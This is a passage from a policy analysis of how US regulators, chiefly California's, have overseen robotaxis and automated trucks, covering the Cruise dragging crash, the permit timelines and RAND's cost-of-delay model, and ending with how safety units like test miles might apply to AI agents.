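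Pony.ai corrected the rounding error that had caused the false alarm, but another false alarm could be just as dangerous if it also shut down the driving system and left a moving car with nothing in control. The California State Assembly doesn't say whether regulators asked about this, but it does say that the DMV restored the permit, required a safety driver, and suspended the permit again over safety violations involving the test drivers.

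Cruise's hard braking took longer to resolve. NHTSA opened an inquiry after complaints that the company's cars braked inappropriately, which had led to several rear-end collisions. The driver behind usually gets the blame for a rear-end crash, so a fault in the car ahead becomes visible only when somebody compares several crashes. A national regulator is well placed to do that.

NHTSA closed the inquiry in August 2024, after Cruise had recalled its software. Cruise had stopped its driverless service about ten months earlier because of a different failure.

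### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Within days of Cruise winning permission that August to run a paid service around the clock, its cars had already blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet, which reduced the number of cars that could fail but didn't fix the software.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the light at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet as it drove toward the side of the road.

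Cruise later explained that the car had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the collision. The car then mistook the collision for a side impact, after which its software was designed to pull over rather than make an emergency stop. A mapping error also kept the car from recognizing that it was already in the outermost lane.

Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, and it is often right after a scrape with another car. But it is dangerous if the car can't tell what it has hit or, if it has hit a person, where that person is now. Regulators therefore have to ask when a car should stay where it is, as well as whether it can pull over safely.

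### What regulators saw

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired, wrote the most detailed account of the next few weeks. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the utilities commission. The firm interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but no regulators, so it describes the disputed meetings mostly from the company's side.

Cruise had evidence of the dragging almost immediately. A contractor at the scene saw blood two to three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped. At 3:45 a.m. a senior employee told colleagues in a company-wide chat that the car had moved after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with regulators.

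Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They gave journalists a statement about the Nissan and showed them a video that ended before the Cruise car reached the woman. They didn't know about the dragging when they issued the statement, but they didn't correct it after they found out.

On 3 October Cruise briefed several authorities. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and let it "speak for itself". At the NHTSA meeting, the connection was poor. The presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The agency learned of the dragging from a copy of the video that Cruise sent about two and a half hours later. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video that day and discussed the dragging with Cruise, but they had no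 power over its permit.

DMV officials didn't remember seeing the dragging, while Cruise employees insisted that they had played the full video. A forensic review couldn't determine whether they had. Ten days after that showing, when Cruise showed the DMV a different recording, an official reportedly asked where the version with nine camera views was. This suggests that the department had seen at least part of the full video, but not that it had seen or understood the dragging. Cruise uploaded the full video for the DMV that day.

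Cruise's written reports were worse. The federal crash-reporting order calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the first report omitted the car's second movement. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted it, and two more senior employees had to approve it. The next report, on 10 October, said there were no updates. Cruise first disclosed the dragging in writing on 3 November, 32 days after the crash, and only after General Motors had pressed it to.

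California's rules also had a gap. The state required a written description of a crash only from companies operating under a testing permit, and this car was in commercial service under a deployment permit, so Cruise concluded that it didn't have to file one. Since April 2026, the DMV has required crash reports under both kinds of permit.

### Suspension, fines and closure

On 16 October, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, including two that the agency knew about only from social media.

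The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It gave two reasons: the car's behavior suggested that Cruise's other cars might also respond badly to a collision with a pedestrian, and Cruise had hindered the department's oversight by not disclosing the dragging. Cruise then stopped driving nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars a month after the crash, according to Newsday.

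The penalties came much later:

- NHTSA announced a $1.5 million civil penalty on 30 September 2024, as reported by Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*. NHTSA's consent order notes that Cruise had also amended four of its crash reports to add missing details.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years on condition that the company cooperate and improve its compliance, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.
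- The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 in a settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

Read alone, Quinn Emanuel's January report gives too favorable an impression of Cruise. The law firm found that the evidence didn't establish that employees had deliberately misled regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of supplying a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since the charge concerned a written report and much of the firm's analysis concerned the meetings.

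The fines add up to about $2.1 million, little for a company owned by General Motors. Losing the permit was far more serious. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human in California, and its chief executive left. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", according to ABC News' *GM scraps Cruise's robotaxi service* (2024). The suspension must have made both problems worse, but it wasn't necessarily the only reason GM stopped the funding.

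Because the reporting rule explicitly asked for post-crash details, prosecutors could show that the report was incomplete. But NHTSA learned what had happened from the video. A regulator that relies on a company's description learns only what its author knew and chose to include, so automatically requiring companies to hand over recordings after a serious crash would be more reliable.

### School buses and a power cut

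Companies don't have to file crash reports for some failures. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in the 2025–26 school year, Aleksandar Bauranov writes in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Drivers must stop for these buses because children may be crossing the road. As with the closed freeway lanes, regulators depend on a witness, a camera or the company itself to learn of these failures.

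The disruption to Waymo's service during the San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025 was obvious. With traffic signals dark, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, for a total of more than 50 hours. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets, according to the California State Assembly.

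This was a failure of the company as well as the cars. A remote worker can sort out the problem when one car can't handle a dark traffic signal, but when the whole fleet has the same problem at once, it overwhelms both the remote workers and the emergency line. Testing cars one at a time wouldn't reveal this. Waymo has since updated the software to handle dark signals better.

Outsiders don't reliably report smaller failures. When San Francisco officials collected emergency calls about stalled robotaxis in 2023, they warned that the calls probably covered only a fraction of the stops. Many of the cars stopped late at night, when few people were around, and most people wouldn't think to call 911 about a stationary car.

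### What companies now owe firefighters and police

In 2024, California's legislature passed a law to deal with such problems, but its main duties weren't yet in force when the lights went out. Since July 2026, companies have had to run a dedicated emergency line whenever their cars are on public roads. A worker who can see the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. The car must also have a two-way voice link so a firefighter standing beside it can talk to the company.

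Each company must give responders a plan that explains how to recognize its cars, tell whether one is driving itself, disconnect the power and move it. Remote workers have to follow responders' instructions and be able to immobilize a car. These requirements are sensible, and officials can check most of them by calling the company or trying to move a car. But a quick answer on an ordinary day is poor evidence of how quickly the company would answer during a power cut. The DMV would learn more from a drill in which dozens of calls arrive at once.

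The same law created notices of noncompliance, which police officers can now write. The officer records the alleged violation, the license plate, the time and the place, and leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as a clear danger to others. The DMV can ask for video, speeds, and the steering and braking commands.

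Notices can therefore capture failures that cause no crash, such as passing a school bus. They also create a record that starts with somebody outside the company, but the company has to deliver it to the DMV. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the California State Assembly found no clear way for them to check that the notice arrived. After the Cruise case, it's odd to rely on a company to report bad news about itself. An easy fix would be for police to send a copy directly to the DMV.

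The notices also carry no specified penalty. A human driver who collects enough tickets loses their license, but no number of notices automatically restricts a fleet. The DMV could use a pattern of notices to justify one of its new restrictions, though it hasn't said how many it would take.

### Do companies repeat one another's failures?

Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning and tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, and the car pushed it along, scraping five parked vehicles. Bauranov sees the same basic mistake in both crashes, because each car moved after a collision when it should have stayed put. The federal crash database contains other cases in which robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

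Bauranov argues that such failures recur because no one requires every company to learn from them. NHTSA can order a recall of vehicles that share a defect, but a defect in Cruise's software doesn't oblige Waymo to do anything. In aviation, by contrast, a crash can change the whole industry. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators found that its speed sensors had iced up, the autopilot had disengaged and the pilots had held the plane in a stall. Airlines around the world then had to train pilots to handle high-altitude stalls, Airbus replaced the sensors on two families of aircraft, and other manufacturers tested their own sensors.

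Bauranov wants Congress to let NHTSA issue similar orders for driverless cars. Each order would describe a dangerous behavior and set a deadline for every company to test for it, fix it if necessary and prove that it had done so. The agency wouldn't have to tell companies how to write their software. He also proposes standard categories for incidents, reports of near misses, independent public analysis of the most serious cases, and a confidential channel like the one American pilots have used to report safety concerns since 1976.

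The Cruise case supports compulsory testing. Cruise published the cause of the dragging in January 2024, several months before the Waymo car hit the barrier. Waymo may well have read it, but publication alone didn't prevent a similar mistake. An order could have required Waymo to show how its cars responded to an object caught underneath or in front of them.

The comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks, though. Bauranov models his proposal on aviation directives, which normally apply to a particular type of aircraft or part, but his version would cover cars with completely different software. Two cars can make the same mistake for unrelated reasons. A rule requiring every car to stay put after a collision would also be dangerous on a railway crossing. Better engines, radar and other changes helped make flying safer, so the long fall in accidents doesn't show how much the lessons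 shared from investigations contributed.

Companies may also have few failures to share, since Waymo provides more than 95% of robotaxi rides in the United States by Bauranov's own figures. Waymo repeated its own failures with the school buses and the closed freeway lanes, and NHTSA doesn't need a new power to deal with those. Orders that cover every company will matter more if Waymo's competitors grow. NHTSA would also need people to write and enforce them, and it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

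### The failures nobody hears about

State testing permits provide a little evidence. All six companies that had applied for Pennsylvania's voluntary testing permit by late 2019 had to supply more documents or clarification before the state approved them. The NTSB doesn't say whether these requests uncovered anything dangerous or only missing paperwork. In California, 62 companies had permits to test with a safety driver in January 2019, but only one had a permit to test without one. The stricter requirements for testing without a driver may have kept unsafe cars off the road, although most of those companies probably weren't ready to remove the driver anyway.

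Safety drivers have probably prevented more crashes than any other safeguard discussed here. In every necessary takeover, a driver caught a failure in time, and California's old reports contain thousands of takeovers. The legal requirement accounts for only part of this benefit, because companies also use safety drivers where no law requires them, as Uber did in Tempe.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because unnoticed faults don't count against any rule, and a state that collects little information will seem to have few failures. Arizona had no public record of trouble with Uber's software until Herzberg died. The NTSB said in 2019 that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules improved safety, and a few famous cases can't replace such a study.

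The table covers the failures for which there is a public account of how the problem came to light, which excludes the school buses.

| Failure | Who noticed | How long it took | What the regulator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018: software failed to predict a pedestrian's path, and the driver was distracted | No regulator before the fatal crash | Cause published 20 months after the crash | Arizona suspended Uber's testing after 8 days |
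| Pony.ai, 2021: a false alarm shut down the driving system | California's DMV, after a crash report | Soon after the crash | DMV pulled the permit; NHTSA's inquiry led to a recall of three cars |
| Cruise: inappropriate hard braking | People who complained to NHTSA | After several rear-end crashes | NHTSA closed its inquiry in August 2024, after a recall |
| Cruise, August 2023: cars blocked emergency responders and intersections | Responders and the public | Within days of the service's expansion | DMV negotiated a 50% cut in the fleet |
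| Cruise, October 2023: car dragged a pedestrian | Cruise staff within hours; NHTSA from the video | NHTSA had the video the next day; the written report took 32 days | DMV suspended the permits after 22 days; federal and state fines followed |
| Waymo, December 2025: cars stopped during a power cut | Emergency dispatchers and the public | The same day | California's 30-second rule for emergency calls took effect in July 2026 |

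## Which rules slowed deployment, and did the delay buy safety?

The clearest long delay that American regulators imposed on automated driving was California's ban on testing automated heavy trucks, which lasted until 2026. Nobody has shown that the ban prevented a crash. Where the public record gives dates, the state's robotaxi permits delayed Waymo by months rather than years, and Waymo still did most of its driverless driving in California. Much of the remaining delay occurred because the technology wasn't ready and investors stopped funding it.

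### California's two sets of permits

California's 2012 law allowed testing with a driver at the wheel, and the DMV issued rules for it in 2014. Companies could not test without a driver until a second set of rules took effect on 2 April 2018, according to the California State Assembly. Those rules created the three stages that still exist: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The April 2026 revision added minimum mileages for moving from one stage to the next and opened the stages to trucks.

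The California Public Utilities Commission issues separate permits for carrying passengers. According to its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, the commission created the first programs in May 2018 as pilots in which companies could give rides but not charge for them. It added programs that allow fares in November 2020. A company needs the matching DMV permit before it can get one from the commission. For driverless rides, it must also write a passenger safety plan that covers matters such as how riders find the right car and reach a person during the trip.

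The early stages could be very narrow. In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission gave Cruise the first permit to charge for driverless rides. The permit limited Cruise to 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph and never in heavy rain or fog (*CPUC Issues First Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Deployment Permit*). Fourteen months passed before the commission let Cruise charge for rides at all hours.

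### Arizona and Texas ask for a declaration

Arizona's governor issued orders on automated cars in 2015 and March 2018, and the legislature put much of the second order into law in 2021, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. In December 2016, the same department was advertising that there were "no special permits or licensing required", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Arizona Issues New Rules On Testing Self-Driving Cars*.

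According to the Alternative Fuels Data Center, a federal database of transport laws, the 2018 order required companies running cars with nobody aboard to send Arizona a written statement that the cars meet the legal requirements, including stopping or reaching another safe state if the driving system fails. Waymo was already running cars there with nobody at the wheel when the governor signed the order, Randazzo reported in The Arizona Republic.

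Texas long required even less. A car had to obey traffic law, carry a recording device, and be registered and insured. A 2025 law also required companies that carry goods or passengers without a human driver to get state authorization, and the state began enforcing it on 28 May 2026. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, an applicant acknowledges six statements, including that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. It also certifies that it has given the state police a plan for emergency workers. The authorization is free and never expires, and the application doesn't require test miles or a safety case.

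The two states differ more in how they respond to safety problems. California's DMV can restrict a fleet immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. In Texas, the department generally acts only if a vehicle's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It then gives the company time to correct the problem before issuing a decision, and the company can ask for a review before that decision takes effect. Waymo voluntarily stopped driving on Texas freeways after its cars entered closed lanes in California, but the Texas process could have allowed it to continue for some time.

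### The same companies in different states

If permits set the pace, companies should go driverless in Arizona and Texas first and in California last.

| Company | Arizona and Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Phoenix: nobody at the wheel by March 2018, rides for the general public from October 2020. Austin: public rides from March 2025 | Driverless testing permit in October 2018, permit for free public rides in November 2022, permit to charge in August 2023 |
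| Cruise | Phoenix and Austin: first driverless rides in December 2022 | Permit to charge in June 2022 |
| Tesla | Austin: paid rides from June 2025 with an employee aboard, and without one in some cars from January 2026 | No driverless permit, and no application for one by February 2026 |
| Aurora | Dallas to Houston: driverless freight from spring 2025 | Permit to test with a safety driver in August 2026 |
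| Kodiak | West Texas oilfield: driverless trucks from early 2025 | Permit to test with a safety driver in August 2026 |

The truck companies had to follow this pattern because California banned their vehicles. The robotaxi companies don't fit it well. Waymo started in Arizona, but it didn't open in Austin until 19 months after it won the right to charge passengers in San Francisco, even though Texas required no permit at the time. Cruise went driverless in San Francisco before it did so in Arizona or Texas.

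Waymo has also driven the most in California, so strict permits didn't keep it out. The Bay Area and Los Angeles account for about 150 million (55%) of the 271.3 million driverless miles it had driven by June 2026. But Waymo had other reasons to operate there, since its headquarters are between San Francisco and San Jose and the two regions have roughly 20 million residents, against 5 million in greater Phoenix. Per resident, it has driven about 18 miles in Phoenix and 7 in the two Californian regions. This doesn't prove that California's rules slowed Waymo, because Phoenix had a head start of several years. A company will put up with a lot of paperwork to reach a market as large as California's, but a smaller state with the same rules might get no robotaxis.

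### Tesla's 562 miles

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has repeatedly said Tesla was waiting for California's approval. On an earnings call in October 2024, he complained of "quite a long regulatory approval process" and said he would be "shocked" if approval didn't come in 2025.

Tesla had not sought approval to run driverless cars in California. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) found from state records that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in the state in 2025, for the sixth year running, and only 562 miles since 2016. It held only the entry-level permit, which allows testing with a safety driver. Waymo had logged more than 13 million test miles and received seven approvals between 2014 and 2023. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, told Reuters that "regulators are ready, and they are not". Tesla's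 "robotaxi" service in the Bay Area used human drivers with driver-assistance software.

Rules can still deter a company from applying at all. Tesla objected in writing to the proposed mileage minimums, to having to test on California's roads and to "overly burdensome reporting requirements". The mileage minimum can't have been much of an obstacle, because it wasn't in force in 2025 and 20 cars driving 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 25 days. The reporting requirements may have mattered more, since a Californian test program would have put Tesla's failures on the public record.

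Texas is better evidence that Tesla wasn't ready. Tesla needed no permit there until May 2026, yet it began with an employee in every car and was still running only a small pilot in February 2026. Tesla has also been willing to apply elsewhere, and asked Nevada for permission to run as many as 5,000 cars in Las Vegas. *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) reported an initial grant of 10, with a speed cap of 45 mph. The day after that report, the commissioners of the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) authorized up to 5,000 in the first year, subject to other conditions.

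We can't tell whether Tesla's absence made Californians safer. Tesla told investors in mid-2026 that its cars had driven 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Even if "notable" covered every injury crash, the zero-failure rule would put the upper bound on the injury crash rate at about eight per million miles, twice the human benchmark Waymo uses for its own cities.

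### Trucks: eight years without supervised testing

Until 28 April 2026, California's 2018 rules barred automated vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds from public roads, even with a trained driver at the wheel. Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck permits that August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). By late September Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*, 2026).

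The ban delayed supervised testing by eight years. By the time it ended, it had delayed driverless freight by about one year, because Aurora's service in Texas began only in spring 2025. The freight delay is still growing. California requires 200,000 test miles within the state, which ten trucks averaging 100,000 miles a year could cover in about two and a half months, so the department's reviews may well take longer than the driving.

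The official reason for the 2018 rules was safety, a reasonable concern because a loaded truck can weigh 20 times as much as a car. But no public case shows that the ban prevented a particular failure, and the ban was unlikely to reveal one because it also prevented the driving that would have produced test data. Allowing tests with a safety driver would have kept a human at the wheel and given the state eight years of evidence about the trucks it now has to judge.

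In its lawsuit, the union accuses the DMV of neglecting the danger to other drivers and of skipping a required study of the economic effects. Delay may have helped truck drivers keep their jobs for longer, which is a real benefit to them but not a safety benefit.

The ban probably slowed the technology less than its length suggests, because the companies tested in Texas instead. Even there, Aurora postponed its launch to finish its own validation. Kodiak had not started driverless long-haul service as of September 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that the company's safety case for the service was 93% complete and that Kodiak expected to start by the end of the year.

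### Cars without steering wheels

Federal vehicle standards were written for cars with human drivers. They did not hold up Waymo, which uses cars with ordinary controls, but Zoox needed an exemption before it could charge for rides in a vehicle with no steering wheel.

NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption from the federal standards on 30 July 2026, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. It began charging in Las Vegas in August 2026, so the federal standards delayed its paid service there by less than a year. Its rides in San Francisco were still free because, as The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* points out, a federal exemption doesn't replace California's permits.

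In February 2022, General Motors asked NHTSA to exempt the Cruise Origin, a van-like robotaxi without manual controls. GM still had no decision in July 2024, when it shelved the vehicle, citing regulatory uncertainty. Cruise had lost its California permits by then, so a quick approval might not have saved the Origin. But an agency that leaves an application undecided for more than two years delays deployment without having to find a safety problem.

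Requiring a steering wheel has some safety value, because a safety driver can use it during testing and a police officer or company employee can use it to move a stuck car. The wheel can't prevent a crash when nobody is in the front seat, and there is no known case of the requirement stopping a dangerous robotaxi.

The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles, over the next two years according to ABC News or per year according to The Road to Autonomy. Either way, the cap limits the harm from an undiscovered fault without holding Zoox back much for now, since Waymo's entire recalled fleet in November 2026 came to 4,488. In June 2026 NHTSA also proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in such vehicles. By July, Tesla was testing its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, on Austin's streets (Curry, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads*).

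### Two approvals for one expansion

Whenever Waymo extends its paid service in California, it needs approval from the DMV and then from the utilities commission. Huneycutt, the commission official who signed the latest approval, gives the dates:

| What Waymo wanted | DMV approval | Waymo's filing with the commission | Commission approval | Days from filing to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To charge for driverless rides in San Francisco | Earlier | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
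| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| San Jose and more of the Peninsula | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Wider areas of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The last expansion took almost nine months after the DMV approved it. Waymo took 68 days to file its papers, and the commission took the remaining 198.

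Commission staff raised substantive questions only once in that time. On 1 May 2026 they asked how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders during a major disruption. Both questions were sensible, and the second followed the San Francisco power cut. Waymo answered in two weeks, and approval came 91 days later. The commission could have asked both questions in February. The protests from San Diego couldn't have changed the outcome, because staff ruled them outside the scope of the review.

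This extra wait probably mattered in San Diego, where Waymo began admitting riders the month after the approval. It mattered less elsewhere. Waymo said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

The commission's longest review gives the least reason to think its reviews improve safety. The commission spent eight months on Waymo's and Cruise's San Francisco applications while city officials described cars stopping in traffic, then approved both on the same day. Within days, Cruise's cars were blocking emergency vehicles. More time might not have helped, because the commission leaves driving safety to the DMV. If the commission reviewed a company's passenger safety plan while the DMV reviewed its car, it would keep whatever benefit the plan has and avoid most of the delay.

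### Laws that require a person on board

California's legislature twice passed bills to require a trained person in every heavy automated truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024, so they did not delay deployment. New York state law still required a person at the wheel when Waymo began testing in New York City in 2025. That ruled out a driverless service there, regardless of how well the cars had performed in Phoenix.

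Supporters of such laws want to protect other road users and drivers' jobs. The safety argument is strong for an immature system but weakens as failures become rarer. A permanent requirement also means a company must keep the safety driver however good its crash record becomes. California's permit stages handle this better because they let a company progress to operating without one.

A manufacturer's request can keep a person in the vehicle even when the law doesn't require one. Aurora's truck maker asked for an observer, and this cost Aurora much of the saving from driverless freight, just as a legal requirement would have.

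### How much of the wait was technology or money?

Waymo's progress in San Francisco gives a rough idea of how much the rules slowed deployment. Sixty-four months passed between the start of California's driverless rules in April 2018 and the commission's decision to let Waymo charge for driverless rides in August 2023. The commission spent eight of those months reviewing Waymo's application. It had no program for charging fares before November 2020, but Waymo waited another two years to apply to charge for driverless rides. The DMV's reviews also took time, and Waymo probably drove some of its test miles more to support its application than to improve the car. Even so, most of the 64 months seem to have gone into making the car work in San Francisco.

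Waymo also waited months after the DMV's approval before offering public rides on freeways. Given what happened in the construction zones, a longer wait might have been better.

Several programs ended for financial reasons, although regulators had allowed them to continue. Argo AI, a developer that was testing in several states, closed in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. General Motors also cited cost as one of its reasons for closing Cruise, though the suspension had probably increased that cost. California's 2026 rules are too recent to explain much of the fall in the number of companies with testing permits.

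In *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), prompted by the commission's August approval, Steven Greenhut of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the state's permitting notoriously slow and bureaucratic. A 198-day review supports that description. But faster reviews would not have solved Tesla's lack of a test program or Argo's need for a new investor.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

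*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) estimates how many lives could be lost through delay. It compares a policy that admits automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares early and late deployment of driverless cars across 500 possible futures. In one example of early deployment, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In an example of late deployment, the cars go on sale in 2040, when they are already nearly perfect, and reach 80% of driving in 30 years. They save 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer. Early deployment saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures.

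A simplified version of the arithmetic explains why the numbers are so large:

lives saved in a year = D × s × g

Automated cars save D × s × g lives a year, where D is the number of deaths there would be each year without them, s is their share of all driving, and g is how much safer they are. If D is 40,000, they save 40 lives a year when they do 1% of the driving and are 10% safer, and 28,800 when they do 80% and are 90% safer.

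Almost all the benefit therefore comes late, and the number of lives lost to a one-year delay depends on what happens afterwards. If the delay keeps the first cars off the road for a year but adoption and engineering then catch up, about 40 lives are lost. If it pushes every later year back by one, the loss is 28,800 lives, the number the cars would have saved in the last and best year of the period.

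California's truck ban looks more like the first case, because the companies could keep learning in Texas. A federal rule that stopped development everywhere would be closer to the second. Waymo's fleet is still so small that pausing it would directly cause few deaths. It drives about one in every ten thousand miles driven in America, so even a flawless fleet would save around four lives a year at the national rate. Injury crashes are a better measure of the harm a pause would do now, and by Waymo's own figures the fleet prevents nearly 1,000 of them a year.

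### What the model takes for granted

RAND says its model doesn't predict how quickly automated cars will improve or spread. Users supply those figures, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. The result in favor of early release follows largely from assuming that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale and that widespread use makes them improve much faster.

Regulators would struggle to confirm that a car is 10% safer than human drivers. Showing this from deaths alone would take several times the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a 20% advantage. The 2017 article acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had passed such a threshold. If a regulator wrongly approves a car that is 10% more dangerous, early release causes additional deaths until the software improves or somebody withdraws the car.

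Waymo's history raises doubts about whether driverless cars need wide deployment to become much safer. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, after driving only a tiny share of the country's miles and relying heavily on simulation. A company could make its cars much safer in a few cities, under permits that let it add cars as the evidence grew, which gave regulators an option between accepting slightly safer cars now and waiting 20 years for nearly perfect ones.

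RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder and president of Nuro and had worked on Google's project. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report. Readers can inspect the model's assumptions, which is the best protection against such a conflict of interest.

A total also doesn't show who lives and who dies. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) raises the possibility that automated cars might reduce deaths overall while killing more cyclists, which the public might not accept. Waymo's figures are reassuring here, showing 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists and 93% fewer involving pedestrians. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object that promises of lives saved have crowded out discussion of other ways to make roads safer. The model compares deploying robotaxis early with deploying them late, and leaves out lower speed limits, which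 a city could introduce without waiting for software.

### Can one scandal set everyone back?

Kalra and Groves themselves took backlash seriously. Kalra warned that anger over a single crash "could grind the industry to a halt", even if the car was relatively safe. Kalra thought the right threshold for deployment lay somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. Their report reached the same view, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

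Public trust is low. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey in which 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, and 61% said they would be afraid to ride in one. The California State Assembly cites another 2026 poll, in which 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for such requirements, commissioned that poll, and its results don't show that a stricter permit would change people's minds.

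The two worst scandals have not stopped the industry so far. California's driverless testing rules took effect 15 days after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Cruise never recovered from its October 2023 crash, but the commission approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles in March 2024. Other companies did slow down after both crashes, and a failure that killed several people at once might have a much larger effect.

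The permit system may have helped contain the damage. When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, Waymo's cars stayed on the road. After a bad crash, a state with no permit to suspend has to either restrict every company or leave them all alone. RAND's model doesn't include this benefit, which could outweigh the few months a well-run permit review takes.

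## What would count as a mile, a takeover or an operating domain for an AI agent?

California can ask a company for 50,000 test miles because everyone agrees on what a mile is. AI agents have no agreed unit of experience, and the obvious candidates give very different harm rates. Of the three concepts, the operating domain carries over to agents best, because a company can lock an agent out of an account more reliably than it can use a map to keep a car out of a construction zone. Takeovers carry over worst, and published data on coding agents already show several of the flaws that made California's disengagement reports hard to interpret.

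### Tasks, actions, hours or money

| Unit | Where it works well | How the harm rate can fall with no less harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Comparing an agent with a person doing the same job | The company counts one job as ten tasks |
| Actions | Counting automatically | The agent takes more small steps |
| Hours | Agents that run continuously | The agent works more slowly |
| Money handled | Payments and trading | A few large, safe transfers swell the total |

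*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. The sessions contain 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or running a command. One harmful action in that collection would give a rate of one in about 18,000 sessions, one in 229,000 prompts or one in 2 million tool calls.

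Tasks are probably the best general unit, because a customer wants to know how likely a job is to end badly. But somebody has to define where one task ends and the next begins. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, handed part of the work to another agent in 48% of the sessions. If Anthropic counted each handoff as a new task, its harm rate per task would fall without any change in the product.

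Model developers often can't count tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts business customers' tool calls because Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same task. A rule requiring task counts would have to apply to the firm running the agent as well as the model's developer.

Hours and money are useful units in fewer cases. A faster model does the same work in less time, so its harm rate per hour rises even if it makes no more mistakes. Money works for an agent that pays invoices, but an agent making one payment of $80,000 has one chance to pay the wrong person, while an agent making 8,000 payments of $10 has 8,000 chances.

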